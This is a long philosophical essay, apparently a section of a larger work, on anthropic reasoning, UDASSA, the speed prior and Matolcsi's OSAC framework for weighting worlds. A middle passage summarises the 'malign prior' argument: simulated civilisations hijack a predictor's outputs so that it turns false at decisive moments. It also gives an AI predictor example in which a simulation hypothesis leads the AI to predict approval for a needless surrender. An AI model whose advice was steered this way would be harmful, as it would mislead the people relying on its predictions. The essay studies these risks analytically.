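The simplest objection is that the odds a person accepts are evidence of what they believe, but aren't the belief itself. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reviews attempts to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem by asking whether a halfer or a thirder would accept bets that are sure to lose money. These arguments generally favour the thirder, but some philosophers reply that a halfer can avoid the losses by using evidential decision theory.

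The reply works because an evidential decision theorist treats accepting a bet now as evidence that she also accepts it at her other waking, so she counts both losses on tails, while a causal decision theorist counts only the current bet. If Beauty loses $1 at each tails waking, the amount she must win on heads to break even depends on both her credence in heads and which decision theory she follows.

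| Probability she gives heads | How she decides | Winnings needed to break even | Probability implied by the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | causally | $1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | evidentially | $2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | causally | $2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | evidentially | $4 | 1/5 |

The two women in the middle rows accept exactly the same bets, but one thinks heads is as likely as tails and the other thinks it is half as likely. Nobody can work out what they believe from their odds without first knowing which decision theory they use. (A more complicated game that the philosopher James Shaw designed in 2013 goes the other way. He argues that the thirder makes the wrong decision in it and the halfer the right one, whichever theory they follow.)

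Even if Beauty cares only about the accuracy of her beliefs, she has to decide whether being wrong twice is worse than being wrong once. Suppose she states a probability *h* for heads and receives a penalty equal to the square of her error, which is (1 − *h*)² on heads and *h*² on tails. One third gives the lowest expected penalty if she adds up the penalties over all her wakings, while one half does if she averages them.

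Matolcsi doubts that anything about belief is left over once we know how someone would bet. He says that anticipating an event means spending time thinking about what would follow from it, and that this time is a stake you lose if the event doesn't happen. Feeling surprise means finding yourself in a situation you hadn't planned for. One of his readers accepted these descriptions but thought that expectations come first and give people reasons to bet, as when someone bets on rain because they expect rain.

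The same reader complained that the betting definition rules out imprecise beliefs without argument. A launcher might be sure the colony's chance of thriving is between 0.3 and 0.8 and have no view beyond that. She would buy a ticket for 0.2 and sell one for 0.9, but she would rather not trade at prices between 0.3 and 0.8. De Finetti's bookmaker can't refuse bets, because de Finetti thought someone who could might never reveal what he believed. This rule guarantees a single number, but the launcher may not have had one in mind before somebody forced her to trade.

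### What a bet takes for granted

A different objection applies even if odds measure beliefs perfectly. A bet needs a condition that decides who wins. If a launcher imagines a bet in which a planet appears if the colony is thriving, she has to understand what it would mean for the colony to thrive. The bet helps her find out how confident she is, but it can't replace the fact, because the fact is what would trigger the prize.

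This matters most for supposed facts that would make no difference to anyone's experience. Suppose someone is offered a happy planet if world A contains more reality fluid than world B. If she believes in the fluid, she can say what odds she would accept. If she thinks the phrase "reality fluid" is meaningless, she can't, because the offer uses the phrase without explaining it. She can still decide which of the two worlds to help, but that decision isn't a bet on how much fluid they contain.

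There are two ways to turn a question into a choice, and they are easy to confuse. The launcher uses an imaginary bet to measure her confidence in an answer. Ines sets aside the question of which copy she is and decides what all the copies should do. Her method makes sense if Adlam is right that there is no further fact about which copy she is. It would be less reasonable for the colony, because the colonists are either alive or dead whatever anyone on Earth decides.

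Matolcsi sometimes applies the method to questions that look more like the one about the colony. He declines to give a probability that Jesus rose from the dead, and instead says that, for complicated philosophical reasons, he mostly acts as if Jesus was an ordinary human. He admits that this position is somewhat awkward. Most people on either side think they disagree about what happened in Jerusalem two thousand years ago, and they don't seem to have misunderstood the question.

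A question can make sense even if no choice depends on it. For example, nobody will ever know whether the number of raindrops that fell on Russell Square last winter was odd or even, and nobody has any reason to care. But the question is clear, because anyone who can count raindrops in a bucket understands what it would mean for the number to be odd or even.

A defender of bets could invent a choice that depends on the answer, such as whether you would rather a happy planet appeared if the number was odd or if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.4. Most people would choose the odd number, and they would be indifferent if we raised 0.4 to 0.5. This implies a sensible probability of 0.5, whereas de Finetti's game gives 0 for both answers. But people can make this choice only because they already understand what it means for the number to be odd, so the bet can't be what gives the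 question its meaning.

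## When weights on the unobservable give strange advice

People can understand a question about an unobservable fact without betting on it, but they need weights before they can act on it. They can test a set of weights by checking whether it gives advice that nobody would want to follow. UDASSA gives an observer-moment more weight when a shorter program can locate it. Matolcsi describes two ways people could exploit this by making the moments they like easier to locate.

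### Building the largest obelisk

A locating program can use anything conspicuous as a landmark. Suppose two civilizations in a mostly lifeless universe have 100 units of wealth each, and it takes a 30-bit program to locate either of them. Another program, of 20 bits, finds the largest golden obelisk. Its length is the same whatever anyone builds, but it leads to whichever civilization has the largest obelisk. That civilization therefore gets 2^10, or 1,024, times its ordinary weight.

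Under UDASSA, an obelisk raises the weight of every moment near it. A civilization that follows UDASSA should therefore build one and then, Matolcsi suggests, hold a really fun party around it.

Its rival can build an obelisk too. Suppose the rival has already spent 98 units of wealth on one, and each unit that a civilization keeps does 1 unit of good. If the civilization spends nothing, it does 100 units of good at its ordinary weight. If it spends 99 units on a larger obelisk, it does only 1 unit of good, but at 1,024 times the weight, so by the formula it should build the larger obelisk. The rival then has the same reason to spend most of what it has left.

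Matolcsi thinks civilizations might agree to limit the race or to build one obelisk together, but he expects some to cheat. He says the race could do some good at first by moving weight from lifeless rock to living people. After that, one civilization can gain weight only by taking it from another.

The obelisk is a joke. Matolcsi guesses that real competitors would do something like calculate very late digits of pi, which is easy to describe and uses enormous resources. But in an earlier essay, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, he describes a friend who accepted this kind of weighting and drew a similar conclusion. The friend said that humanity's creation of the hottest object in the known universe was "surely a great benefit to our souls".

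Letting programs describe probability distributions dealt with the problem of quantum coins. It doesn't stop the race, because a moment with a short address still gets far more weight than a typical one.

A determined supporter could accept the advice. One reader of Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* defends caring about the total simplicity of good and bad experiences instead of their number, and adds that counting people also requires deciding where one person ends and another begins. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks counting needs no assumptions, but it doesn't make the obelisk more attractive. The guests at the party would enjoy themselves just as much without the obelisk, and their civilization would have the resources for many more parties.

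### Writing a world into existence

In Matolcsi's other case, physicists discover that our universe has very simple laws and therefore a lot of weight. But its usable energy will run out, so nobody in it can live forever. Mathematicians design the rules of a better world with unlimited time and resources. People who want to live there add uploads, complete computer models of their brains, to the program for the new world.

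Nobody can run this program, because it never ends and our universe has finite resources. Under UDASSA nobody needs to run it, since every computable world already counts, with a weight that depends on the length of its shortest program. But a program that contains whole brains is extremely long. If it has 10^16 bits, it gives the new world a weight of 2^−10^16, which is too small to be useful.

So people print the program and paste copies of it all over the galaxies. There is now a much shorter program for the same world:

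1. Run the program for our universe.
2. Find the most common long text in it.
3. Run that text as a program.

These instructions only have to find the text, not contain it. If steps 2 and 3 take 100 bits, the new world gets 2^−100 of our universe's weight. Hutter estimated that picking out a tenth of a second of one person's life on Earth takes about 146 bits, so the new world would still have as much weight as 2^46 such moments, or about 2,800 lives of eighty years.

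The launchers of the colony ship also worked for people they would never hear from, but the launch affected what happened to those people. The printed copies change the new world's weight but nothing that happens in it, because its history follows from its rules whether or not anyone writes them down. On the realist reading, people would be making a world more real by putting up posters, which Matolcsi finds very strange. On the care reading, anyone who dislikes the advice can reject the formula.

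### Charging for running time

The short programs in both cases take a very long time to run, because they must work through the history of the universe before they find the obelisk or the text. One of Matolcsi's readers therefore suggested the speed prior, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which penalizes a program for its running time as well as its length. Each doubling of the running time lowers a program's weight about as much as one extra bit of length does.

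This penalty is too mild to stop the obelisk race. Suppose the obelisk program has to search the first trillion years of history, while an ordinary address on Earth needs only the first 13.8 billion. If every year takes the same number of steps, the search takes about 72 times as long, and the penalty is about 6 bits. The obelisk saved 10 bits, so its builders still have about 14 times their ordinary weight. Matolcsi notes that aliens who lived six billion years after the Big Bang would have only about a one-bit advantage over us, which we could overcome with a bigger obelisk.

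Matolcsi thinks the penalty fails against the printed world too. The text already includes complete brains, so its people can begin their happy lives as soon as the program starts, with little computing beyond what it took to reach the text. The reader replied that finding the most common text might mean running our universe far into the future. Matolcsi answered that our own lives also come after a lot of computation. A penalty strong enough to rule out the printed world might also favour a world that began yesterday, with false memories and fossils already in place.

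Quantum mechanics makes the dilemma worse. The best general methods for simulating it on an ordinary computer need about twice as many steps for each extra entangled two-state particle. Each particle would then add another bit to the penalty, and the universe has a great many particles. In the discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one reader pointed out that a fixed limit on running time will usually exclude our universe. Another replied that he only wanted a predictor that worked, and that most of science consists of approximations that take little computation.

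That reply is reasonable for predictions, but a running-time penalty creates a particular problem for anyone who cares about unobservable outcomes. A law that deletes whatever crosses the horizon avoids all the computation that distant things would have needed. If those things account for all but a trillionth of the work, deleting them reduces the penalty by about 40 bits, which is more than the 30 bits the deletion clause adds. The speed prior would then give more weight to the world where the colony vanishes, so the launchers would stay at home.

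### Swaying a prediction from inside

The obelisk builders try to raise their own weight in a sum over all worlds. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the inhabitants of one world might also manipulate predictions made in another. Writers on the subject call a prior that allows this "malign".

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in detail. Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict how a long record will continue. Every program that has printed the record correctly so far contributes to the prediction. Some of these programs simulate a world and print what happens at one place in it. If intelligent beings evolve in such a world, they may work out which places a short program would read, and take control of them. They could then make the program print the record correctly for years, and print something false when an important decision depends on the prediction.

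The universal prior penalizes extra instructions, but a program that predicts correctly and then switches doesn't need one for the switch. The inhabitants decide to switch as their world runs, so the program contains only the laws and starting conditions that eventually produce them. Xu guesses that such a world might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. The predictor's evidence that it is making an important decision with this particular prior might amount to a million bytes, so a program that starts with a simple inhabited world could still be much shorter than that evidence.

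One objection is that the inhabitants might not bother, because simulating other worlds in enough detail to know what people there are predicting would take computing power they could spend on themselves. Xu replies that much of the computation doesn't grow with the number of worlds they influence, and there are many worlds to influence. Another objection is that civilizations with opposite aims would cancel each other out. Xu thinks that may not happen, since weights fall so quickly with length that a single simple world might dominate a given decision. His argument requires only one such world, so it doesn't matter if most civilizations aren't interested.

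Another doubt is whether the manipulators could know enough about the universal prior to control it, since no one can calculate it exactly. The objection in the discussion of *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, which the forum writer nostalgebraist started, is that manipulation requires a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. One reply is that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. But these differences in efficiency show only that a gap is possible, not that beings in a simple world could find one.

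Wyeth at first saw nothing to fix. He thought that if the prior gives weight to the idea that we live in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps we should too. He changed his mind because the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictor is a physical part of the world. Under the prior, the observations might have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, and it takes extra bits to specify that they come from a living being's instruments. Manipulators are interested only in beings who make decisions, so a program that produces manipulators needs few of these extra bits. Wyeth compares this to someone who concludes that a conscious creator must have wanted him, because it was so unlikely that he would be a conscious being instead of a rock.

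He still doubts that the manipulation would work. For it to work, the manipulators' world has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants also have to care about worlds they will never visit. Each time an important moment passes without interference, the hypothesis loses weight. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

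Matolcsi argues in an earlier essay that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. He imagines an AI that honestly predicts whether a president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to them. The AI infers that it is probably in a simulation, because civilizations could simulate many such moments with few resources. It also guesses that the simulators want people to give in and will show it an approving president if people do. It therefore predicts approval for giving in, even though people would easily have won the war.

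On his account, the main mistake was to ask for a probability without asking how much depends on each case. Like Ines with her ship, the people should choose what does the most good outside the simulations, where far more depends on their decision. But simulators with a large enough universe could promise more than the real world contains. To resist such promises, the agent needs to limit how much any one hypothesis can contribute.

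### Caring in several ways at once

*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last essay in Matolcsi's series, includes such a limit. He calls his proposal Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, or OSAC. The agent doesn't choose a single formula for weighting worlds and moments. It has a list of distributions, each of which spreads its concern over worlds and moments in a different way, and it gives each distribution a weight according to how much it cares about it. In symbols, the value of an act is:

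V(*a*) = Σ *c*(*d*) × *v*(*d*, *a*)

The sum runs over distributions *d*, and *c*(*d*) is how much the agent cares about each. The term *v*(*d*, *a*) is how well things go on average across *d* if the agent and everyone whose choice depends on the same reasoning do *a*. We assume *v* has an upper limit, which we can set at 1.

Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.02 to a distribution that covers all of space and time, with each billion years after the Big Bang counting 1% less than the one before. An act that raises the average from 0.2 to 0.3 is then worth 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Even if astronomers discover a hundred times as many stars, this distribution can't contribute more than 0.02. The same limit stops the agent's decision from being dominated by a stranger's promise of an incomprehensible number of happy people, or by anyone's promise of an infinite reward in heaven. Matolcsi estimates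 that about one part in 10,000 of his influence comes from acting as though an existing religion were true, and he says the size of the reward can't increase that share.

He treats the weights as provisional. He acts on a rough guess at the weights he would settle on after long reflection, just as people act on their current moral views while expecting to improve them.

Matolcsi gives distributions based on mathematical simplicity only about 0.1% of his care. The rest goes to many others, such as ones that favour the most dramatic worlds, the best worlds or the worst. He thinks it is cheating to start with a prior that considers only simplicity, because people came to like simple laws after watching physics succeed. If a voice from a burning bush explained that this was the most just of all possible worlds, he doesn't think he should dismiss the explanation because he had already picked his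 prior.

Matolcsi cares mostly about dramatic worlds, but he doesn't prepare for dragons, because what he observes changes what his choices can affect. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.5 to worlds full of dragons and 0.5 to worlds with none, and 1% of people in the dragon worlds have never seen a dragon. Carrying a sword improves a life by 0.1 where there are dragons and makes it worse by 0.01 where there are none. For people who have never seen a dragon, carrying a sword gains 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 and loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so they should leave it at home. For people who have seen dragons, carrying one gains 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0495 and loses nothing. The best policy depends on whether the agent has seen a dragon, but the weights stay at 0.5 in both cases.

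Matolcsi uses the same reasoning to explain why he mostly acts as a materialist. He sees a world with simple laws, so he can directly affect only such worlds, which get 0.1% of his care. He could affect the dramatic worlds only by some peculiar route, perhaps because a god in the most dramatic world raises his heirs in plain ones. Matolcsi gives 0.1% weight to the idea that simple-looking worlds are the way to reach the others, then divides that by four because such stories are unnatural. His indirect influence is then 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25, or about 0.00025, compared with 0.001 for his direct influence. So about a fifth of his total influence is on the non-mathematical distributions.

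The 0.1% is invented, but it hardly affects the answer because it appears in both figures and cancels. One reader asked why it should be the same in both. Matolcsi replied that both depend on how odd it is to give simple physics a special value, whether he does so or a god does. That is plausible, but one could reject it, and the result depends on it. If gods were ten times as fond of simple physics as he is, the indirect influence would be larger than the direct influence.

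He then reduces the fifth to about 1%, partly because he seems to live at an unusually important time for simple worlds, and partly because it is hard to know what a dramatic god would want. Because of that 1%, he thinks he should try to become someone who would decide well in very strange circumstances, and perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The self-indication assumption is a rule for reasoning from one's own existence. It favours a theory in proportion to how many observers in one's own situation the theory implies. A well-known example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows what is odd about it. Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they run an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence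 already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as probable.

Matolcsi uses a version about fine-tuning, the idea that life is possible only if certain constants of physics fall in a narrow range. On theories A and B, there are a million equally real worlds, one for each value of some constant from 1 to 1,000,000. On theory A all of these worlds can support life, while on theory B only one can, and the theory doesn't specify which. Scientists think the theories are equally plausible, and then measure the constant in our world as 343,551.

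Theory A guarantees observers who see that number, while theory B gives only a one in a million chance that the inhabited world has it. The self-indication assumption therefore gives theory B a probability of about one in a million. Matolcsi thinks this is too harsh, since convincing anyone that life needs finely tuned constants would then take extraordinary evidence.

Under OSAC, he asks of each theory how much of what he cares about he could affect if it were true. The table shows his six distributions, with *p* as the weight of the broadest. He gives narrower distributions less weight, and he gives a distribution that covers only inhabited worlds half the weight of the corresponding one that covers all worlds.

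| Distribution | Weight | Share that people can affect | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds, on either theory | *p* | half | 0.5*p* |
| All worlds, if A is true | 0.1*p* | all | 0.1*p* |
| All worlds, if B is true | 0.1*p* | almost none | about 0 |
| Inhabited worlds, on either theory | 0.5*p* | all | 0.5*p* |
| Inhabited worlds, if A is true | 0.05*p* | all | 0.05*p* |
| Inhabited worlds, if B is true | 0.05*p* | all | 0.05*p* |

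People can affect only half of the broadest distribution because nearly all of theory B's worlds are empty. The total influence is 1.2*p*, and the last row is almost the only part that depends on theory B. Theory B therefore gets 0.05 / 1.2, or about 4%. Matolcsi suspects that on either theory people can affect at most a negligible part of all worlds. If so, only the three rows for inhabited worlds matter, and theory B gets 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8.3%. He would use these figures as his betting odds.

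Now suppose theory B had predicted that the inhabited world was number 343,551. The self-indication assumption gives each theory a probability of one half, because each implies exactly one inhabited world with that number. The successful prediction only makes up for the million-to-one disadvantage that theory B had before the measurement.

OSAC favours theory B here by odds of about 43,000 to 1. People who measured some other number would know that theory B was false, so they face a different decision from ours. On theory A, we can therefore affect only one world in a million. Adding up that share across the distributions gives theory A an influence of about 0.00000115*p*, while theory B's influence remains 0.05*p*.

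Under the self-sampling assumption, the main rival to self-indication, people reason as if they were a random draw from the observers that a theory implies. This gives theory B a probability of one half when B doesn't specify a number and near certainty when B specifies the right one. OSAC matches self-sampling on the successful prediction and otherwise falls between self-sampling and self-indication, because the table mixes distributions that count empty worlds with ones that average only over inhabited worlds.

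### Refusing by judgement

Matolcsi rejects the advice in both the obelisk and printed-world cases. The weights he eventually settles on may depend partly on how easy a moment is to describe, but he is confident that they will include some kind of "no shenanigans" clause. He doesn't define shenanigans. Deliberately building a landmark to gain weight clearly counts, but it isn't obvious whether the physics experiment that produced the hottest object in the known universe should count too.

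He believes that any formally defined distribution will be open to trickery, which seems too strong. His own example, which weights all of space and time by distance from the Big Bang, gives a region the same weight whatever anyone builds there. The drawback of such a distribution is that even a civilization that filled its galaxies with joy would hardly change the average, because most of space is empty and will stay empty.

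*PSA: There's a third option in the "measure problem"* (2026) objects that weights based on care seem "a bit unmotivated", and suggests doing without them. Toby Ord has defended the use of number systems in which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. If these systems can handle every possible world, an agent could add up all the good there is. Another apple tree would improve even an infinite orchard, but an obelisk would add nothing, since everyone counts the same. However, an infinite sum in these systems can depend on the order of its terms, so someone has to choose the order. The post suggests that the most principled choice may be one that a universal computer provides. That could bring back a preference for simplicity, and perhaps the reason to build the obelisk.

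Matolcsi worries that he could invent weights for each puzzle until he got the answer he wanted. His treatment of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, shows how this might happen. After faults twice delayed its start in 2008, some people wondered whether the machine would have destroyed the world, leaving survivors only in the quantum branches where it failed. Averaging over the inhabited branches in which people built a deadly machine would make each fault strong evidence of danger, much as theory B gained from its correct prediction. Matolcsi gives that distribution very little weight because he finds it unnatural. He prefers to average over all inhabited branches where the danger is real. In most of those, people were wise enough not to build the machine, so the faults are weak evidence of danger. His answer is sensible, but it depends on which groupings he finds natural.

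Invented numbers are less of a problem when changing them doesn't change the conclusion. If Matolcsi cared a tenth as much about the inhabited worlds of either theory taken alone, theory B's 4% would fall to about 0.4%. But if theory B had named the right number, the odds in its favour would still be about 4,500 to 1. His rules also exclude some answers. He says that when he splits a distribution in two, the parts should weigh less together than the whole. If the two theories get equal weights and only inhabited worlds matter, then a theory B that names no number can't reach 25%. Someone who thinks the fair answer is one half has to reject the framework or change its rules.

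Ordinary ethics also relies on judgement. Most people would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if they came across a road accident, and keep it if they just felt tired, but they have no formula for the cases in between. The dying man had no rule for deciding that his cousin's inheritance was worth 5. So it is hard to fault OSAC just because a person has to choose its weights.

However, the weights in OSAC also play the role that beliefs play in other decision theories, and people usually want their beliefs to be harder to adjust than their values. Someone who keeps changing her mind about how much rain to expect can check her forecasts against the weather, but no observation will correct her weights for worlds beyond the horizon. Almost the only check on those weights is to choose them for one problem and keep them for the next, even when the answer is unwelcome. Matolcsi would like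 to have several people apply OSAC separately to puzzles he hasn't discussed, and see whether they agree. He expects that they would if they thought deeply enough, though he isn't certain.

Under OSAC, a strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering and might be expected to prefer an empty universe, can have a reason to create more lives. Matolcsi found this result himself and says it is the conclusion he is least comfortable with. Suppose that ten inhabited galaxies in other quantum branches are full of misery, which scores −1. If we fill ten galaxies of our own with lives that contain no suffering, which score 0, the average over inhabited galaxies rises from −1 to −0.5, which OSAC counts as an improvement. This looks a lot like the obelisk, since the weighted average improves but the people who are badly off suffer no less.

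A negative utilitarian could avoid this conclusion by giving no weight to averages over inhabited worlds, and Matolcsi thinks that position may be tenable. But those averages also kept theory B from losing nearly all its influence in the presumptuous philosopher case. If we remove the three rows for inhabited worlds from the table, theory B's share of the remaining influence is one in a million, the same as under the self-indication assumption.

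## What the reduction does to belief and truth

When Matolcsi gives theory B 4% of his influence, he decides how he will bet, but he takes no view on whether theory B is true. He could treat every question about unobservable facts this way and still make all his decisions. But this wouldn't settle whether there are facts he has left out, and people who say that such questions are "really about what to do" often don't make clear whether they think there are.

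### A weak reduction and a strong one

The weak reduction is a claim about decisions. When a group of worlds agree on everything an agent could ever observe, the agent can choose its best policy without settling which of them is actual. It needs only a weight for each world *w* and a utility, U(*f*, *w*), for how that world's history goes under each policy *f*.

The strong reduction is a claim about what facts there are. Someone who holds it accepts that the colony thrives in some worlds and dies in others, but denies that there is any further fact about which of these worlds is ours. She thinks that once she has described the worlds and decided how much she cares about each, there is nothing left to be right or wrong about.

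Anyone who uses expected utility already accepts something like the weak reduction. A walker can decide whether to take an umbrella without first settling whether it will rain, and his expected utility calculation has no term for whether it actually does. There is still a fact about whether it rains. Likewise, the lack of such a term for the colony doesn't show that there is no fact about the colony.

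Other arguments for the strong reduction have similar gaps. Ines and Tom load the same cargo although one has more confidence in the cold world and the other cares more about it. We can't tell from their choices which of them has which state of mind, but that doesn't make the two states the same. Wei Dai leans towards the care reading because a prior looks arbitrary and values may be arbitrary too. But one reader of *Probabilities are not the right concept* objects that two things can both be arbitrary and still be different. This reader gives a high probability to the sun rising tomorrow because he finds the rules behind induction intuitive, not because he cares more about worlds with sunrises.

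Another reader said that one of the main insights of UDT is that probabilities measure care. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't sure one followed from the other and had thought of the two as separate questions. That seems right, since a realist can also choose a policy without updating.

To get from the weak reduction to the strong one, we need a premise about meaning, such as that a claim has no content beyond its role in choosing. Carlsmith defends a similar view of ethics. He thinks that if there is no independent moral reality, ethics is better understood as a very general way of deciding what to do than as an attempt to describe one. But his argument starts by assuming that there is no such reality. The launchers can't simply assume that there are no facts about the ship after it left, because they watched it leave and the laws they have tested imply that it went somewhere.

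### The creationist and the atheist

Suppose a creationist thinks that God made the world six thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rock, and an atheist thinks that animals left them. The two expect the same results from every dig. On the strong reduction, the creationist cares mostly about young worlds and the atheist about old ones, and neither is mistaken.

A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked Wei Dai whether a creationist and a rational atheist would then differ only in taste. Wei Dai answered that thinking something doesn't make it so. The right beliefs and decisions still depend in a lawful way on a person's preferences, so each of them can reason badly. This answers the charge that any belief or decision is right for a given person, but it doesn't give the creationist or the atheist a reason to say that the other is wrong.

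The creationist and the atheist would both reject this description. The creationist is making a claim about what happened, not expressing a preference for young worlds, and the atheist is denying that claim.

A defender of the care reading can say that most real disputes about creation aren't like this one. A creationist who argues that radioactive decay in rocks points to a young Earth is wrong about what an old world would contain, however much he cares about young worlds. Another of Wei Dai's readers pointed out that many people think God is impossible. If they are right, no possible world contains God, so there is no such world to care about. Others replied that some possible worlds, perhaps simulated ones, would come close to what the popular religions describe.

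Tastes can also differ only so far, because a finite brain can't spread its care very differently from the universal prior. In the discussion of Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), a comment that appears to be Wei Dai's compares this limit to the usual defence of the universal prior, which is that observations eventually close the gap between it and the right prior. The comparison fails for the creationist and the atheist, because no observation will ever close the gap between them, and a brain needs very little space to store a strong preference for young worlds.

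Matolcsi accepts the consequence in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. He says some people may give religion more weight because their values differ from his, and that we should be cautious about calling this crazy.

He doesn't extend the same tolerance to theories that differ only in how a coin landed. He would give theories with different fundamental laws their own distributions, but he would not do this for each result of the coin toss. Yet a coin that lands beyond the horizon is as unobservable as the laws there. He treats the coin as a plain matter of fact because it seems mundane, but people will disagree about what is mundane, and many creationists would include God.

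### Learning what one can affect

Suppose that before the colony ship leaves, the launchers give weight 0.7 to worlds where its engine is sound and 0.3 to worlds where it is faulty. A test light turns green in 90% of the sound worlds and 20% of the faulty ones. If the light turns green, ordinary updating puts the probability that the engine is sound at 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or about 91%.

On the care reading, the weights stay at 0.7 for a sound engine and 0.3 for a faulty one. What the launchers do on seeing green affects only worlds where the light is green. Of their care, 0.63 goes to green-light worlds with a sound engine and 0.06 to those with a faulty one, so sound-engine worlds hold 91% of the care they place on worlds they can now affect. They launch in the same cases as before, but they have learned which worlds their act affects instead of which world is actual.

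One of Matolcsi's readers asked what kind of update this could be for someone who has given up probabilities. Matolcsi said it means following one branch of a policy, as people do when they carry a sword only if they have seen dragons. The reader concluded that there is a single policy, with different actions for different observations.

This way of thinking can clear up confusion about evidence. People sometimes argue that eighty years without a nuclear war tell us little, because most of us would be dead if there had been one. Suppose we give equal weight to two theories. On the first, those years pass without a nuclear war in 90% of histories, and on the second in only 10%. The peace we have observed then favours the first theory by nine to one. Now suppose that a nuclear war kills nine people in ten, and that we reason as if we were random survivors. About 99% of survivors would remember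 peace on the first theory and about 53% on the second, so the same evidence favours the first theory by less than two to one.

Matolcsi rejects the weaker figure. He expects civilization to recover even from repeated nuclear wars and eventually to settle the stars. Decisions in histories with and without a war therefore matter about equally in the long run, and the smaller number of survivors gives us no reason to discount the evidence.

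But a share of influence also depends on things that aren't evidence at all. Matolcsi's own calculation for existing religions shows how. He starts from the fifth of his influence that still goes to non-mathematical worlds after he has seen simple physics, and then makes three reductions:

- He divides by 100, because the story needs a God who mostly hides but still sends a few prophets. This leaves 0.2%.
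- He divides by 5, because his effect on the distant future matters less under most religions. This leaves 0.04%.
- He divides by 3, because the religions he knows leave out much of what he cares about. This leaves about 0.013%, which he rounds to 1 in 10,000.

The division by 100 is at least about how natural the story is. The other two have no bearing on whether a religion is true, and without them the answer would be 1 in 500. If pressed for the probability that Jesus rose from the dead, Matolcsi will say 1 in 20,000 as the least misleading figure, though he warns that it isn't really a probability. A listener who wants to know what happened in Jerusalem could easily misunderstand him.

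He could avoid this by reporting the factors separately. But then he would need a word for the factor that doesn't reflect stakes or values, and the obvious word is "belief".

### Accuracy with nothing to aim at

Many philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief think the aim of belief is accuracy. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce used this idea, rather than arguments about betting, to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

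Suppose that a launcher is 0.6 confident that the colony is thriving and also 0.6 confident that it isn't. Her penalty is the sum of her squared errors, where a true statement has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0. This comes to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the colony is thriving. If she had given each statement 0.5, the penalty would have been 0.5 either way. She can therefore see that her beliefs are further from the truth than they need to be, even though she will never learn whether the colony is thriving.

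On the strong reduction, no actual world fixes which statement is true. Joyce's argument still works surprisingly well, because 0.5 and 0.5 get the lower penalty in every world. But the launcher can no longer be more accurate than someone else whose numbers also obey the laws of probability.

Suppose one person gives a weight of 0.9 to the colony thriving and another gives it 0.1. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81 in worlds where the colony thrives, and the reverse in worlds where it doesn't. If each person averages the errors using their own weights, each gets 0.09 for themselves and 0.73 for the other, so each judges their own view to be more accurate. A realist would add that one of them actually has an error of 0.01 and the other 0.81, though nobody will ever know which.

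One reader worried that Wei Dai's view confuses having accurate beliefs with getting what one wants. Another replied that we can treat accuracy as one of the things a person wants. Forecasters already do this when a scoring rule rewards them for good predictions. A defender of the care reading could then ask what use a score is if nobody will see it.

That question is awkward for her, because she began by accepting that outcomes nobody will see can matter. If the colonists' lives count even though no report will reach Earth, she can't dismiss the accuracy of a belief about them just because nobody on Earth will check it. She has to hold instead that there is no fact for the belief to match, and that doesn't follow from the score being useless.

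### Pooling evidence and pooling tastes

Two engineers start with even odds on whether the ship will survive the crossing. They run separate tests, and each ends up at 4 to 1 in favour. If the tests are independent, someone who trusts both engineers should combine the results and give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%.

Suppose instead that neither engineer has run a test, and each cares four times as much about worlds where the ship survives as about worlds where it doesn't. There is no reason to multiply their ratios, because a compromise between two people who both care 4 to 1 is still 4 to 1.

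A third person who hears only "4 to 1" from each engineer doesn't know which case she is in. The same difficulty arises in averaging many forecasts. Averaging usually works because the forecasters are all trying to estimate the same quantity, so some of their errors cancel. If the numbers express care, the forecasters aren't estimating a shared quantity and have no errors to cancel.

Ordinary testimony relies on a link between the speaker and the fact. One of Matolcsi's readers suggests asking the friend who thinks Bigfoot is 50% likely to be next door how his mind came to be connected with the state of the room. He may say "fifty-fifty" about anything that either happens or doesn't. We can ask a geologist or a witness the same question. But if the launchers' weights for worlds beyond the horizon only express how much they care about those worlds, the question doesn't apply to the weights.

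The best reply is that people should share their evidence instead of their final odds. An engineer can report that a sound ship is four times as likely to pass her test as a faulty one. This is a fact about what happens in each kind of world, and anyone can combine it with their own weights. Realists have to do much the same when they start from different priors, so the additional loss is smaller than it seems.

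Matolcsi also expects people to cooperate over values. If two people have strong moral intuitions about different subjects, they can pool their resources and follow whoever feels more strongly about each one. But this is a trade, so its terms depend on what each side wants and can offer, whereas the odds of 16 to 1 depended on how good the tests were.

### What stays factual

The care reading replaces fewer facts than its critics sometimes fear. If a program defines a world, it is a mathematical fact what that world contains and what happens there if the agent follows a given policy. If an engineer thinks a pump will work in a world whose laws imply that it will jam, she is wrong, whatever she cares about.

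The reduction does not make logic a matter of preference, as some people worry it would. A contradiction is impossible whether or not anyone cares about worlds that contain it. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, a person could want her family to be safe both if the digit is even and if it is odd. Once she has a proof that it is even, she can still care about the odd case, but her caring doesn't change the digit.

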